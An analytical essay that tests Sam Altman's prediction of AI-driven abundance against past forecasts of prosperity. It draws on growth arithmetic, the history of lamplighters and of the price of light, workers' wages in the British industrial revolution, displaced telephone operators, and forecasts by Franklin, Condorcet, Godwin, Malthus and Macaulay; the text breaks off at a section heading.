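# Past predictions of great prosperity and what they imply for forecasts of AI abundance

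## The lamplighter comparison and the claims inside it

On 23 September 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay on his personal blog about what artificial intelligence (AI) would do for human life. It closes with the lamplighter, who once lit a city's gas street lamps at dusk. Altman writes that nobody wishes for that job back, and that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. He adds that if we could skip ahead a hundred years, "the prosperity all around us would feel just as unimaginable."

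Most of the essay concerns a much shorter period than the century in those sentences. Altman expects that "within the next couple of decades" people will do things that would have seemed like magic to their grandparents. He says this kind of progress is not new but "will be newly accelerated". He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may arrive in "a few thousand days" (three thousand days is a little over eight years). He describes personal teams of AI experts, a virtual tutor for every child, software assistants that coordinate a patient's medical care and, further off, AI systems good enough to help design their successors and advance science in every field. He is more cautious elsewhere in the essay, writing that the great triumphs will come incrementally and that most jobs will change more slowly than people think. The following year, in *The Gentle Singularity*,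 Altman (2025) predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

Altman gives no growth rate or income figure in the 2024 essay, so we have to supply our own to compare the essay with what happened after earlier forecasts of the same kind.

### Three claims

The essay contains at least three claims about prosperity, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

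The level claim is that people a century from now will be many times richer than we are. The lamplighter sentences contain this claim if "unimaginable" means a large multiple of today's income. Relevant evidence includes the long record of average incomes and any reason to think that growth will continue, speed up or gradually end.

The speed claim is that AI will make living standards rise much faster than they have so far. Altman makes it with the words "newly accelerated". Useful evidence would show output or income growing well above its old pace for years, with some reason to attribute the change to AI. The effects of electricity and computers on growth rates are indirect evidence.

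The distribution claim is that the gains will reach most people, including those whose jobs disappear. Altman writes that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". The word "can" matters because he also warns that without enough chips and energy AI will become "mostly a tool for rich people". To test the claim, we would look at middle and low incomes, and at what later happened to people in the occupations that machines took over.

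### Compound growth and the level claim

The usual measure of average living standards is real GDP per person. Statisticians add up the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, divide by the population and adjust for inflation, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) explains. Figures for the distant past deserve some caution because no country's official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900, so historians often estimate it from wages and the size of towns.

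A related measure, labour productivity, is output per hour worked. GDP per person equals labour productivity multiplied by hours worked per person. If people take some of their gains as shorter working weeks, productivity rises faster than GDP per person.

Growth compounds because each year's percentage increase applies to an income that already includes earlier growth. An income that grows at a rate g per year reaches (1 + g)ᵗ times its starting value after t years, and takes ln m ÷ ln(1 + g) years to reach m times that value.

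| Growth a year | Multiple of income after 20 years | Multiple of income after 100 years | Years for an eightfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 209 |
| 1.5% | 1.3 | 4.4 | 140 |
| 2% | 1.5 | 7.2 | 105 |
| 3% | 1.8 | 19 | 70 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 130 | 43 |
| 15% | 16 | 1.2 million | 15 |
| 30% | 190 | 250 billion | 8 |

Over a century, raising annual growth from 1.5% to 2% makes a society about seven times richer instead of about four. The hundred-year figures in the bottom two rows are absurd, so anyone who forecasts growth of 30% a year must mean a burst lasting some years, not a permanent rate.

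The 2% row roughly matches American growth over the past 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026). An earlier survey by Jones, *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts income per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold rise. If the same pace holds for another hundred years, Americans will be about seven times richer, which is most of the prosperity predicted in the lamplighter passage. That would not require AI to do more than earlier technologies did, so Altman's closing sentence could come true even if AI turned out to be a disappointment.

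So the comparison alone cannot establish the speed claim. It holds if growth accelerates, and it also holds if growth carries on as before.

"Just as unimaginable" could mean more than a sevenfold rise, depending on when the lamplighter lived, which Altman doesn't specify. If he lived in the 1920s, an equal leap over the next century would require roughly the growth rate of the past century. If he lived in 1870, matching the full 17-fold rise within a hundred years would require growth to average about 2.9% a year. That is clearly faster than the American trend, though still far below the rates that AI optimists discuss.

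### What would show a change of speed

The claim about speed can be tested within twenty years, because by then the difference between slow and fast growth would be obvious even without precise statistics. The table's twenty-year column shows that people would be about 50% richer than today at 2% annual growth, and about sixteen times as rich at 15%.

The boldest forecasts are of explosive growth, with world output growing at about ten times its recent rate, or roughly 30% a year. According to Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*, Silicon Valley's "evangelists" believe that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms most people at most desk jobs, will soon lift annual growth to 20–30% or more. Jones takes acceleration seriously but expects less of it. In his fastest simulation, every task becomes automated at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling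 of the number of transistors on a chip, and growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Even 13% growth would be a complete break with the past and, if sustained, would multiply incomes eightfold in 17 years.

Rapid technical progress is not by itself evidence for any of these numbers. Altman's line about grandparents and magic is a claim about what people will be able to do, and capabilities can grow much faster than incomes. Jones's favourite example is computing. Each of us now has about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2%. He explains this with "weak links". Producing almost anything takes many different tasks, and the tasks that improve slowly limit total output. In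 a May 2026 talk, he calculated that because software makes up about 2% of American GDP, an infinite supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports another of his illustrative calculations, in which GDP rises by 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

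A one-time gain of 19% is large, equal to about nine years of ordinary growth. Spread over twenty years, it would add a little under one percentage point to the annual growth rate. Lasting acceleration requires feedback, in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas produce further automation. Altman's remark about AI systems that help build better ones suggests the same mechanism. Jones also includes it in his model, which is why he gets growth that explodes "but slowly". He and those who forecast faster growth disagree mostly about how long the weak links will last.

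Jones also raises the possibility that ordinary growth depends on major inventions. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, and none of them visibly changed the long-run American growth rate. Perhaps such inventions have no effect on it, or perhaps growth would have slowed without them and it took all of them to keep it at 2%. In the second case, 2% growth over the next century will also depend on new inventions, and AI may be the one that sustains it. AI would then matter a great deal to the level claim even though the speed claim was false. The growth record alone can hardly distinguish the two explanations, since nobody has observed how the economy would have grown without these inventions.

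### Who gets the gains

Several early replies to Altman focused on distribution. Fast Company Middle East's *The problem with Sam Altman's vision for a 'shared prosperity' from AI* granted that a bright future might be coming but doubted that everyone would share in it evenly. McKay used the lamplighter to make the point in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*. He observes that the lamplighter was already surrounded by unimaginable prosperity in his own day but had no access to it, and that if he were brought into the present, his reaction would depend on where he landed.

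The figures support McKay on this. According to Our World in Data, average income in the poorest countries is still below $1,000 a year, less than a fiftieth of the average in rich countries. Allowing for differences in how the two series treat prices, it is also below the American average in 1870. The level claim has come true for people in London and New York, but not yet for a good part of the world.

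Average income can hide the same problem inside a country. Suppose ten people earn 10 each. If one person's income rises to 710 and the other nine gain nothing, average income rises eightfold. Real economies are less lopsided than this, but the example shows why no figure for GDP per person, however high, can confirm the distribution claim. Jones points out that labour is the main thing most people have to sell, and that this could change. He adds that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous output to redistribute, but he leaves open whether governments would redistribute it and how hard the transition would be.

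The person who loses the job is usually not the one who marvels at the future. A century of growth is little comfort to a worker who is 45 when the machines arrive. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes how economists who study AI and employment have gone back to the weavers of the Industrial Revolution for this reason. Altman treats the lamplighter as an easy case, a job that no one misses. Hoel (2025), in *In the Light of Victory, He Himself Shall Disappear*, calls it a particularly bad example, because the Victorians were fond of their lamplighters and some mourned the gas lamps.

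### Learning from older forecasts

Nobody can check Altman's hundred-year prediction before 2124. The main reason to study forecasts from 1830 or 1930 is that they have had time to succeed or fail. There are two ways to go wrong when studying them.

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by assuming that a past rate of change continues. In a paper on the outlook for American growth, Jones notes that projecting 2% growth into the future is a simple method that has worked very well so far, but warns that growth theory gives reasons to expect both slower and faster growth. The lamplighter passage in Altman's essay relies on the trend continuing, while the speed claim is true only if the trend breaks. A long run of steady growth is good support for the first and, if anything, counts against the second, so finding the lamplighter passage persuasive is not a reason to be as confident in the speed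 claim about the next twenty years.

The 2% line has a mild selection effect, a distortion that arises when outcomes filter the cases we see. Economists draw the line for the United States because it represents the "frontier", which Jones defines as the richest countries of a given period, and a country's past growth helps determine whether it belongs in that group. A forecaster in 1870 did not know which country's growth economists would be charting in 2026.

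Filtering is worse with forecasts, and it works in both directions. An optimist can list visionaries who were laughed at and turned out to be right, while a sceptic can list promises that came to nothing. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) leans towards the sceptic's list. It notes that similar predictions came with steam, electricity, cars, telephones, television and the internet, and that although each of these changed the world, none solved its stubborn problems as the promoters had said it would. Altman told Axios that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was an aspiration and not a literal statement. He was borrowing a 1950s phrase about electricity, which people remember mainly because electricity never became that cheap.

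Neither list can be used to estimate how often forecasts of plenty come true, because both leave out the forgotten ones. It is better to take one period at a time and compare its predictions, including obscure and famous ones, gloomy and hopeful. Forecasters in the same period had much the same statistics and had lived through the same boom or slump, so comparing them can help show whether they were reasoning about the next century or only reacting to the previous ten years. Each forecast also needs separate scores for level, speed and distribution, because a writer can be right about how rich people will become but wrong about how soon, or about who will share in the wealth.

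## What happened to lamplighters and to the price of light

Lamplighting ended recently enough that we can trace the trade in New York down to its last two men, and light has one of the longest price histories of any product. We can use both histories to check whether later prosperity really was beyond what a lamplighter could imagine, and whether it reached people like him.

### The trade in New York

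A lamplighter had to visit each gas street lamp every evening. Sunday Magazine's *The Descent of Lamp-Lighting* (2024) quotes a 1924 article by the journalist Bertram Reinitz, which describes how the lamplighter pushed a lighting stick into the lamp with a "deft twist", pulled down a hook and applied the flame. Reinitz wrote that a man who had mastered the twist could support a family, often a large one, on his pay and even send his oldest boy to high school. Altman assumes nobody would want the job now. The blog post *Where Sam Altman Gets It Terribly Wrong* suggests that some of today's bored and stressed workers would gladly take it, though its author admits to having no proof.

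Lamplighters' working hours depended on when the sun set and rose. According to Papers Past's *Lamplighters Gone*, a newspaper report from August 1929, New York's street lamps burned for about 4,000 hours in 1928, or nearly eleven hours a night, so a lamplighter's evening and morning rounds were about that far apart. The trade had once employed more than 500 men, and about 40,000 gas lamps had recently disappeared from the city. If those men tended those lamps, each looked after about 80. Since he couldn't light them all at once, he lit half before the official time and half after it.

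New York got its first electric street lamps in 1880, but someone still had to go round and switch them on. Central control, introduced in 1904, ended most of this work by letting a substation regulate the lamps from a distance. By 1929 a single mechanic could light as many as 2,000 lamps with one switch, in between other duties. Boys still turned the lamps on and off in a few streets on the Lower East Side, but the 1929 report predicted that they would soon lose their work too.

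New York's lamplighters went on strike on 24 April 1907. Carl Frey, the economic historian who wrote *The Technology Trap* (2019), describes the night in *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. Manhattan's 25,000 gaslights stayed dark, and many people complained to the police. At nine o'clock the only bright public places were a few roads across Central Park, which had electric lamps. New Yorkers could see how much they depended on the lamplighters and that electric lamps might replace them.

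The last two gas lamplighters gave up their poles in the summer of 1929 and started looking for other jobs, a few months before the stock market crash. Almost fifty years had passed since the first electric lamp, so a man who was middle-aged in 1880 had little to fear from it, but a man who was 20 at the time of the strike would have been about 42 when the trade ended.

### How many hours of work buy an hour of light

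The technology that put the lamplighters out of work also made light cheap. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, measured how cheap by pricing the light itself instead of the candles, oil or electricity that people bought to get it. His unit was the lumen-hour. A lumen measures light output, and a candle gives about 13 lumens, so a candle that burns for an hour supplies about 13 lumen-hours.

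Nordhaus first had to measure how much light the old devices gave. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, by the economist Tim Harford, describes how Nordhaus burned 9 kg of wood in front of a light meter and got three hours of flickering light. He then lit a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, and an eggcup of oil burned all day, more brightly than the fire.

With those measurements, we can calculate how much work it took to buy light. If a unit of fuel costs p and yields e lumen-hours, and an hour's work pays w, then buying 1,000 lumen-hours takes 1,000 × p ÷ (e × w) hours of work. A prehistoric household had neither prices nor wages, so for the wood fire we count the time spent gathering and chopping the wood.

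In the eighteenth century, sixty hours of work a year, spent either making tallow candles or earning the money for them, kept one candle burning for 2 hours 20 minutes every evening. At 13 lumens, that is 13 × 2⅓ × 365, or about 11,000 lumen-hours a year, so 1,000 lumen-hours took roughly 5.4 hours of work. The table applies the same calculation to Harford's other examples, treating all the electric bulbs as equally bright.

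| Source of light | What 60 hours of work bought | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prehistoric wood fire | The equivalent of a modern bulb for 54 minutes | 60 hours |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | One candle for 2 hours 20 minutes a night for a year | 5.4 hours |
| Carbon filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days of continuous light | 14 minutes |
| Tungsten filament bulb, 1920 | More than 5 months | Under a minute |
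| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years | 2 seconds |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years | 0.4 seconds |

The work needed to buy a given amount of light fell about 45,000-fold from tallow candles to fluorescent bulbs. Better lamps account for much of this. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists the light each device produced per watt: 0.1 lumens for a candle of spermaceti (a wax from sperm whales), 0.25 for an early gas lamp, 2.6 for an electric bulb in 1883 and 68 for a compact fluorescent in 1992. That is a nearly 700-fold improvement from the candle to the fluorescent bulb. The rest, a factor of very roughly 70, came from wages rising much faster than the price of energy.

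In a separate British estimate, *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2015) found a smaller fall, with the real price of lighting dropping 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000. Part of the difference comes from the units. A real price compares light with other goods, while Nordhaus's measure compares it with an hour's pay, which bought many times more goods in 2000 than in 1800.

Almost none of the fall in the price of light happened before the industrial era. In a radio interview, WFDD's *history light 6 minutes and 47 seconds*, Nordhaus calls the improvements from Babylonian times to about 1800 "very modest" and says the pace increased enormously after that.

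### Why the statistics miss it

A price index follows the same goods from one year to the next. That works well for a loaf of bread, but when households switch from kerosene to electricity, the statistician has to join two price series, and a simple join treats the switch as if it saved the buyer nothing. If 1,000 lumen-hours cost 10 cents by kerosene and 4 cents by electricity in the year of the switch, the index omits that drop because it follows kerosene prices before that year and electricity prices after it. An index of the price of a kilowatt-hour similarly misses improvements in bulbs, because it doesn't change when each kilowatt-hour gives more light.

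Nordhaus compared his price of light with a conventional index and found that the index had overstated the growth in price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 over nearly two centuries, starting in about 1800. The error averages between 3.5% and 4% a year.

This matters for the word "unimaginable" because statisticians use price indexes to adjust GDP for inflation. If an index overstates inflation, measured growth in living standards is too slow. The roughly 17-fold rise in American income since 1870 may therefore understate how much better off people are. Even a very large income could not have bought some of what we now have. George Washington calculated that burning one spermaceti candle for five hours a night would cost him £8 a year, or more than $1,000 in today's money. Such a candle gives 13 lumens, so a year of this use would produce about as much light as a modern bulb does in 21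 hours.

Light is an extreme case, though, and it was never a large part of people's spending. econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018) puts spending on light at about 4% of a middle-class urban household's income in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) reports an estimate by the lighting researcher Jeff Tsao that the world has spent about 0.72% of its GDP on light for 300 years.

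We can use these shares to estimate how much richer cheap light has made us. If people always spend a share s of their income on light, a fall in its price by a factor of F benefits them as much as a rise in income by a factor of Fˢ. For the 3,000-fold fall in Britain, the gain is about 6% with Tsao's 0.72% share and about 38% with the 4% share of 1800. (Equitable Growth claims that better lighting since Babylon has made us "90% richer", but its own figures give about 9%.) Either gain is small compared with a 17-fold rise in income, for the same reason as in Jones's example of free software.

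Nordhaus's result changes the overall picture only if price indexes have missed similar gains in many other goods. They probably have missed some, in medicine and travel for example. Harford gives the example of the journey from Lisbon to Luanda, which once took months by sail and now takes hours by air, so comparing fares alone makes little sense. The error is surely much smaller for housing or haircuts. GDP probably understates how far life has changed since the gaslight era, by an amount nobody knows. This supports the level claim much more than the speed claim, since unmeasured gains were part of the old growth rate too, and acceleration would require them to become larger than they used to be.

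### Whether workers shared in the gains

In an essay quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Altman promises "shared prosperity to a degree that seems unimaginable today". Britain's industrial revolution is the usual test case for such promises because it was the first time machines raised output per person for generations.

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares what British workers produced with what they earned. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. In the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen names the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, about when wages were starting to catch up.

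Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a great deal of capital. Demand for capital pushed the rate of profit from around 10% in the late eighteenth century to above 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Property owners did most of the saving, so higher profits paid for more factories and machines. Once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, wages rose along with productivity. In his model, the surge in inequality helped finance industrialisation and ended without deliberate intervention.

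Other historians dispute the wage figures. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) cites two rival series for the same sixty years, in which real earnings rose by 46.5% (Gregory Clark) and 35% (Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf). Clark's figures show no pause. Allen had already rejected Clark's earlier work as no improvement on the existing series, and Crafts, who disagrees with Allen on many points, sees no good reason to prefer either rival series.

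Crafts also objects that the gap between output and wages narrows even on Allen's data. He recalculates the rise in output per worker as 39%, and Allen's own cost-of-living index gives an 18% rise in wages. He also distinguishes two measures of real wages. One adjusts pay for the prices of what workers bought, much of which was food, and shows how they lived. The other adjusts pay for the prices of what the country produced, and shows what share of national income workers received. Those products included cotton cloth, which Britain exported in bulk and which was rapidly becoming cheaper. By the second measure, wages kept up with output over the longer run. Labour's share rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and the growing share of profits came at the expense of landlords.

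If Crafts is right, workers gained little mainly because there was little growth to share, not because industrialists took their portion. He adds that the population was growing so fast that, under pre-industrial conditions, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820. Holding them steady was an achievement, but it was far from abundance. Depending on the series, British wages grew by between 0.2% and 0.6% a year from 1780 to 1840, which means a rise of between 8% and 29% over a forty-year working life.

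Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that wages catch up with productivity only when new technology creates useful tasks for workers, as well as replacing them in old ones, and workers have enough power to claim a share of the proceeds. They credit the later improvement in Britain to industries such as the railways, which needed many new kinds of worker, and to trade unions, wider voting rights and laws on working conditions.

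The dates support only part of this. Real wages in Allen's series were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, before Parliament gave many urban working men the vote in 1867 or put unions on a secure legal footing in 1871. But from 1860 to 1900, wages grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker by only 1.03%. Political reform is therefore a better explanation of how much workers gained after 1860 than of why the pause ended. Cheap American grain also raised real wages in those later decades.

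Such institutions also help workers in general more than they help a particular trade. New York's lamplighters had a union affiliated with the American Federation of Labor, but a union can bargain only while the employer needs its members' work.

### The telephone operators

To learn what happened to the people whose jobs disappeared, we need to follow individuals rather than rely on national averages. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) does this for American telephone operators.

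In 1920 operators connected telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 2% of working women in the United States did this job, including about 4% of those who were young, white and American-born. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced most local operators with mechanical switches in exchanges that served more than half of the network. In each place, after two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires to the old switchboards and connected the new equipment within minutes.

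Otherwise similar towns switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in company archives and local newspapers and used them to compare towns that had switched with towns that had not. They focused on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

Feigenbaum and Gross studied the existing operators separately from the young women who came after them. The existing operators were hard to follow from one census to the next because most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers used family trees that descendants had posted on a genealogy website. They traced about 27,000 operators for ten years and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods and with operators in cities that had kept their switchboards.

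Operators in the cities that switched did worse. Ten years later:

- They were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, which is about a third off the rate at which they would otherwise have stayed.
- Those who had been 26 or older were about 7 points less likely to have any job.
- Those still working were about 10 points more likely to have dropped to a lower-paying occupation.

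These averages understate the losses of operators who wanted to stay, because turnover ran as high as 40% a year and many of the women would soon have left anyway. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a government survey of 78 displaced operators. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18 of them, 33 had found work elsewhere, and 27 were in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

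The next cohorts of young women fared much better. After a city switched to dialling, the number working as operators fell by 50% to 80%, but their overall employment rate did not measurably change. More became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and more worked in restaurants, at lower pay. Most of the extra secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for the newly available workers. They doubt that the new switches made other businesses more productive, because dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year and telephone rates usually went up.

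The estimated effect on young women's employment is close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval includes a loss as large as the number of operator jobs. The wage data are also consistent with a rise or fall of 10%. Recovery depended on the local economy, and employment among young women fell after the switch in the cities where the first years of the Great Depression were worst.

### The lamplighter's great-grandchildren

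A lamplighter with twenty years in the trade had more in common with the older telephone operators than with the girls who left school after the dial telephone arrived. New York's last two lamplighters also had to look for work just before the Depression, and American output per person took about ten years to return to its 1929 level. A lamplighter's daughter who learned to type had better prospects. Any great-grandchildren of those last two would be adults now, and could light a room for an evening with the pay from a few seconds of work.

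Taken literally, Altman's sentence about a lamplighter who "could see the world today" holds up well. It describes what the lamplighter's great-grandchildren have, and the history of light suggests that GDP figures, if anything, understate their prosperity. But the sentence fails as reassurance for people who are about to lose their own jobs, because the lamplighter didn't live to see the world he would admire.

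## Predictions of open-ended progress, 1780 to 1900

In *To Joseph Priestly* (1780), a letter to the English chemist, Benjamin Franklin regretted that he would not live to see the progress he expected. He wrote that nobody could imagine how far "the Power of Man over Matter" might extend in a thousand years. Farmers might do less work and harvest twice as much, doctors might prevent or cure every disease, including old age, and people might learn to make heavy loads weightless so they could move them easily. He was less confident about moral progress, but wished that men would "cease to be Wolves to one another".

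Franklin's thousand years run until 2780, but farmers have already far exceeded his estimate. English wheat fields now yield more than five times as much per acre as they did in his day, with a small fraction of the labour. Medicine has partly fulfilled his prediction, but his prediction that people would learn to remove the weight of objects remains unfulfilled.

### Condorcet and Godwin

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution. It was published in 1795, the year after he died in a prison cell. Condorcet held that progress would vary in speed but would never reverse, unless a cataclysm changed the earth itself.

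Condorcet's last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, describes the economy he expected. Better machines would save time and labour, a smaller plot would feed more people, and each person would work less and live more comfortably. Inequality would shrink, though not vanish, once the law stopped favouring the rich. He also wanted workers to pool their savings in funds similar to modern pensions and social insurance. These would support the old, widows and orphans, with contributions calculated from life expectancy.

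Condorcet expected the average length of life to keep rising, and he distinguished two senses in which the rise could be "indefinite". Average lifespan might approach a limit without ever reaching it, or it might eventually pass any given figure. In modern notation, A − B·e^(−kt) rises forever without reaching A, while A + kt has no upper limit. He admitted that nobody knew which kind of curve lifespan followed. French life expectancy has since risen from around 30 years to more than 80, and we still don't know. Any forecast of unlimited progress has this problem, because a long run of improvement fits both kinds of curve.

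William Godwin had published similar hopes in England in 1793. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) calls him the founder of philosophical anarchism, and in *Of Property* he imagined a society that shared its goods equally without a government to enforce it. Godwin wrote that mills, looms and steam engines already saved so much labour that nobody could say where the improvement would stop. A plough might one day work a field "without the need of superintendence", and manual labour would more or less end. Sparta's citizens had lived off the work of slaves called Helots, and Godwin expected the laws of nature to fill that role in the future.

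Godwin conceded that new machines frightened workers and might cause them temporary distress. He thought only a society of equals could welcome them without dispute, so his prediction about distribution had to come true before the plenty he forecast would benefit everyone. He also credited Franklin with the conjecture that "mind would one day become omnipotent over matter". Franklin was more cautious in his letter to Priestley, where he allowed a thousand years for progress.

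The plough Godwin predicted arrived 229 years after his book, when John Deere showed a tractor in 2022 that can plough with nobody in the cab. Leisure has not grown as much as he expected. He calculated that half an hour of work a day would be enough, or about 180 hours a year, and the average American worker still works about ten times that.

### Malthus's reply

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, thought both men had overlooked simple arithmetic. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as the American population had, while the food supply could at best grow by the same fixed amount every 25 years. He took Britain's population as 7 million and assumed the country grew just enough to feed them. After t years, there would be 7 × 2^(t/25) million people and food for 7 × (1 + t/25) million. After a century, there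 would be 112 million people and food for 35 million.

Malthus predicted that any gain in living standards would be temporary. If food became more plentiful, people would marry earlier and more of their children would survive, until population growth returned everyone to bare subsistence. No reform, he wrote, could lift the pressure of population on food "even for a single century". In his reply to Godwin, he said outright that Britain could never hold 112 million people, because misery would keep the population down to what the land could feed.

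Malthus's theory described the past very well. English wages rose steeply after the Black Death killed a third or more of the population, then drifted down again as numbers recovered. For centuries, better farming had mostly increased the population rather than living standards. Malthus had evidence that population could double at regular intervals, but he based his assumption that food supply grew by fixed steps only on his own sense of what was generous. That assumption guaranteed his conclusion, because a quantity that keeps doubling will always overtake one that grows by fixed steps.

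The census counted 10.5 million people in Great Britain in 1801 and 37 million in 1901, slightly more than Malthus thought the island could possibly feed after a hundred years. On the whole, the British of 1901 ate better than their great-grandparents. Much of their food came from abroad, since railways and steamships had opened the prairies to British buyers. Output per worker also grew too fast for population growth to cancel the gains. From the 1870s, couples had fewer children even as they became richer, and the average fell from about five per woman to about two by the 1930s.

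Malthus had assumed that the passion between the sexes would stay the same. It probably did, but people learned to limit births despite it. Condorcet had foreseen something like this. He wrote that if the earth ever approached its limits, people would by then see that they had a duty to give their children happiness, not merely existence.

Malthus's theory fitted several centuries of evidence and began to fail at about the time he published it. This is a reason to be cautious about arguing that growth cannot speed up because it has long been steady.

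### Macaulay's picture of 1930

In January 1830, Thomas Babington Macaulay published "Southey's Colloquies on Society" in the *Edinburgh Review*, a review of a book by the Poet Laureate, Robert Southey. Southey hated factories, thought people had been happier in the early sixteenth century, and believed the country was rushing toward ruin. Macaulay replied that poor relief cost about 20 shillings per inhabitant in rural Sussex but only 4 in industrial Lancashire, and that Manchester's yearly death rate had fallen from one person in 28 to one in 45 since the mid-eighteenth century.

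Macaulay asked why, "when we see nothing but improvement behind us", we should expect only decline. He knew of no country that had become less prosperous over fifty years of peace and tolerable government. Britons had said that the national debt would ruin them when it was £50 million, then £140 million, then £240 million, and each time the country had grown rich enough to carry it. If someone had told Parliament after the financial crash of 1720 that by 1830 London would have twice as many people, the death rate would have halved and coaches would reach York in 24 hours, Macaulay wrote, nobody would have believed it, though all of it would have been true.

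This was a good answer to Southey, who had offered no evidence that decline was coming. It puts the burden of proof on the pessimist, but it gives no rate of growth and doesn't rule out bad decades, some of which soon followed. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney later estimated that life expectancy in Britain's large towns fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 30 in the 1830s.

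Macaulay listed what he would say about 1930 if he were to prophesy, then insisted that "We prophesy nothing". We can still check his list against what happened.

Macaulay imagined fifty million people living in "these islands" in 1930. How accurate that was depends on whether we count Ireland, which was all part of the United Kingdom when he wrote in 1830 but had mostly left by 1930.

| | 1831 | About 1930 |
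|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 16.3 million | 44.8 million |
| Ireland, north and south | 7.8 million | 4.2 million |
| Both islands | about 24 million | about 49 million |

"These islands" most naturally includes Ireland, so Macaulay's forecast was only 2% too high. The total was close because Great Britain's population nearly tripled while Ireland's fell by almost half. Macaulay had written that hunger severe enough to make people eat grass and nettles was unheard of in England "or even in Ireland". Fifteen years later the potato crop failed. About a million Irish people died, more than a million emigrated, and the population kept falling for decades.

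The British of 1930 were better fed, clothed and housed. Life expectancy in England and Wales had risen from about 41 years to about 61, which would be hard to explain if people were eating and living worse. But much hardship remained. Parliament passed a new slum-clearance act in 1930, and in 1936 the nutritionist John Boyd Orr estimated that half the population had a diet inadequate for full health.

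**Machines "on principles yet undiscovered" in every house.** This is the most impressive of these predictions. Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction, the principle behind the electric generator, in 1831, the year after the review appeared. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in the 1880s. Macaulay was wrong that every house would have such machines. In 1930 only about a third of British homes had electricity, and there were about three million radio licences for more than eleven million households.

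Eight months before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, Macaulay predicted that there would be no roads but railways and no travel except by steam. For seventy years he seemed right, but by 1930 Britain had about a million private cars, as well as buses, electric trams and a few airliners. He had assumed that no new kind of transport would follow the steam railway.

Macaulay predicted that by 1930 farms would reach the tops of Ben Nevis and Helvellyn. Nobody has ploughed either summit, and British farmers cultivated less land in 1930 than in 1870 because imported grain was so cheap. Like Malthus, Macaulay assumed that a larger population would have to grow its own food.

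In 1830, Macaulay predicted that by 1930 Sussex and Huntingdonshire would be wealthier than the richest parts of Yorkshire's West Riding were in his day. Nobody measured county incomes then, but this almost certainly came true. He also predicted that the national debt that worried his readers would come to seem trifling and could easily be paid off in a year or two. That debt was about £800 million, and by 1930 the government collected roughly that much in a single year. It could have paid off the old debt as easily as he said, but the First World War had left it with a new one of about £7.5 billion.

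In the economist Angus Maddison's historical series, long a standard source for scholars, British GDP per person rose from about $1,750 in 1830 to $5,440 in 1930, in 1990 prices. That is a 3.1-fold rise, or 1.1% a year. Part of it comes from a change in territory, since the 1830 figure includes Ireland, which was much poorer, and the 1930 figure leaves out the Irish Free State. For Great Britain alone, the rise was about 2.5-fold, or 0.9% a year.

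The future that Macaulay thought "many people" would call insane required growth of about 1% a year, half the later American rate. That was still faster than in the century before he wrote, when British income per person grew by well under 0.5% a year, so a projection of that trend from 1830 would have been too pessimistic.

Macaulay avoided that error, and his forecast was nearly right, partly because he exaggerated past growth. He wrote that the population had increased tenfold and wealth a hundredfold, apparently since the sixteenth century, which would make each person ten times richer. Modern estimates suggest that income per person had only about doubled. A tenfold rise over three hundred years is about 0.8% a year, and another century at that rate would multiply income per person by 2.2.

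### The forecast falls due

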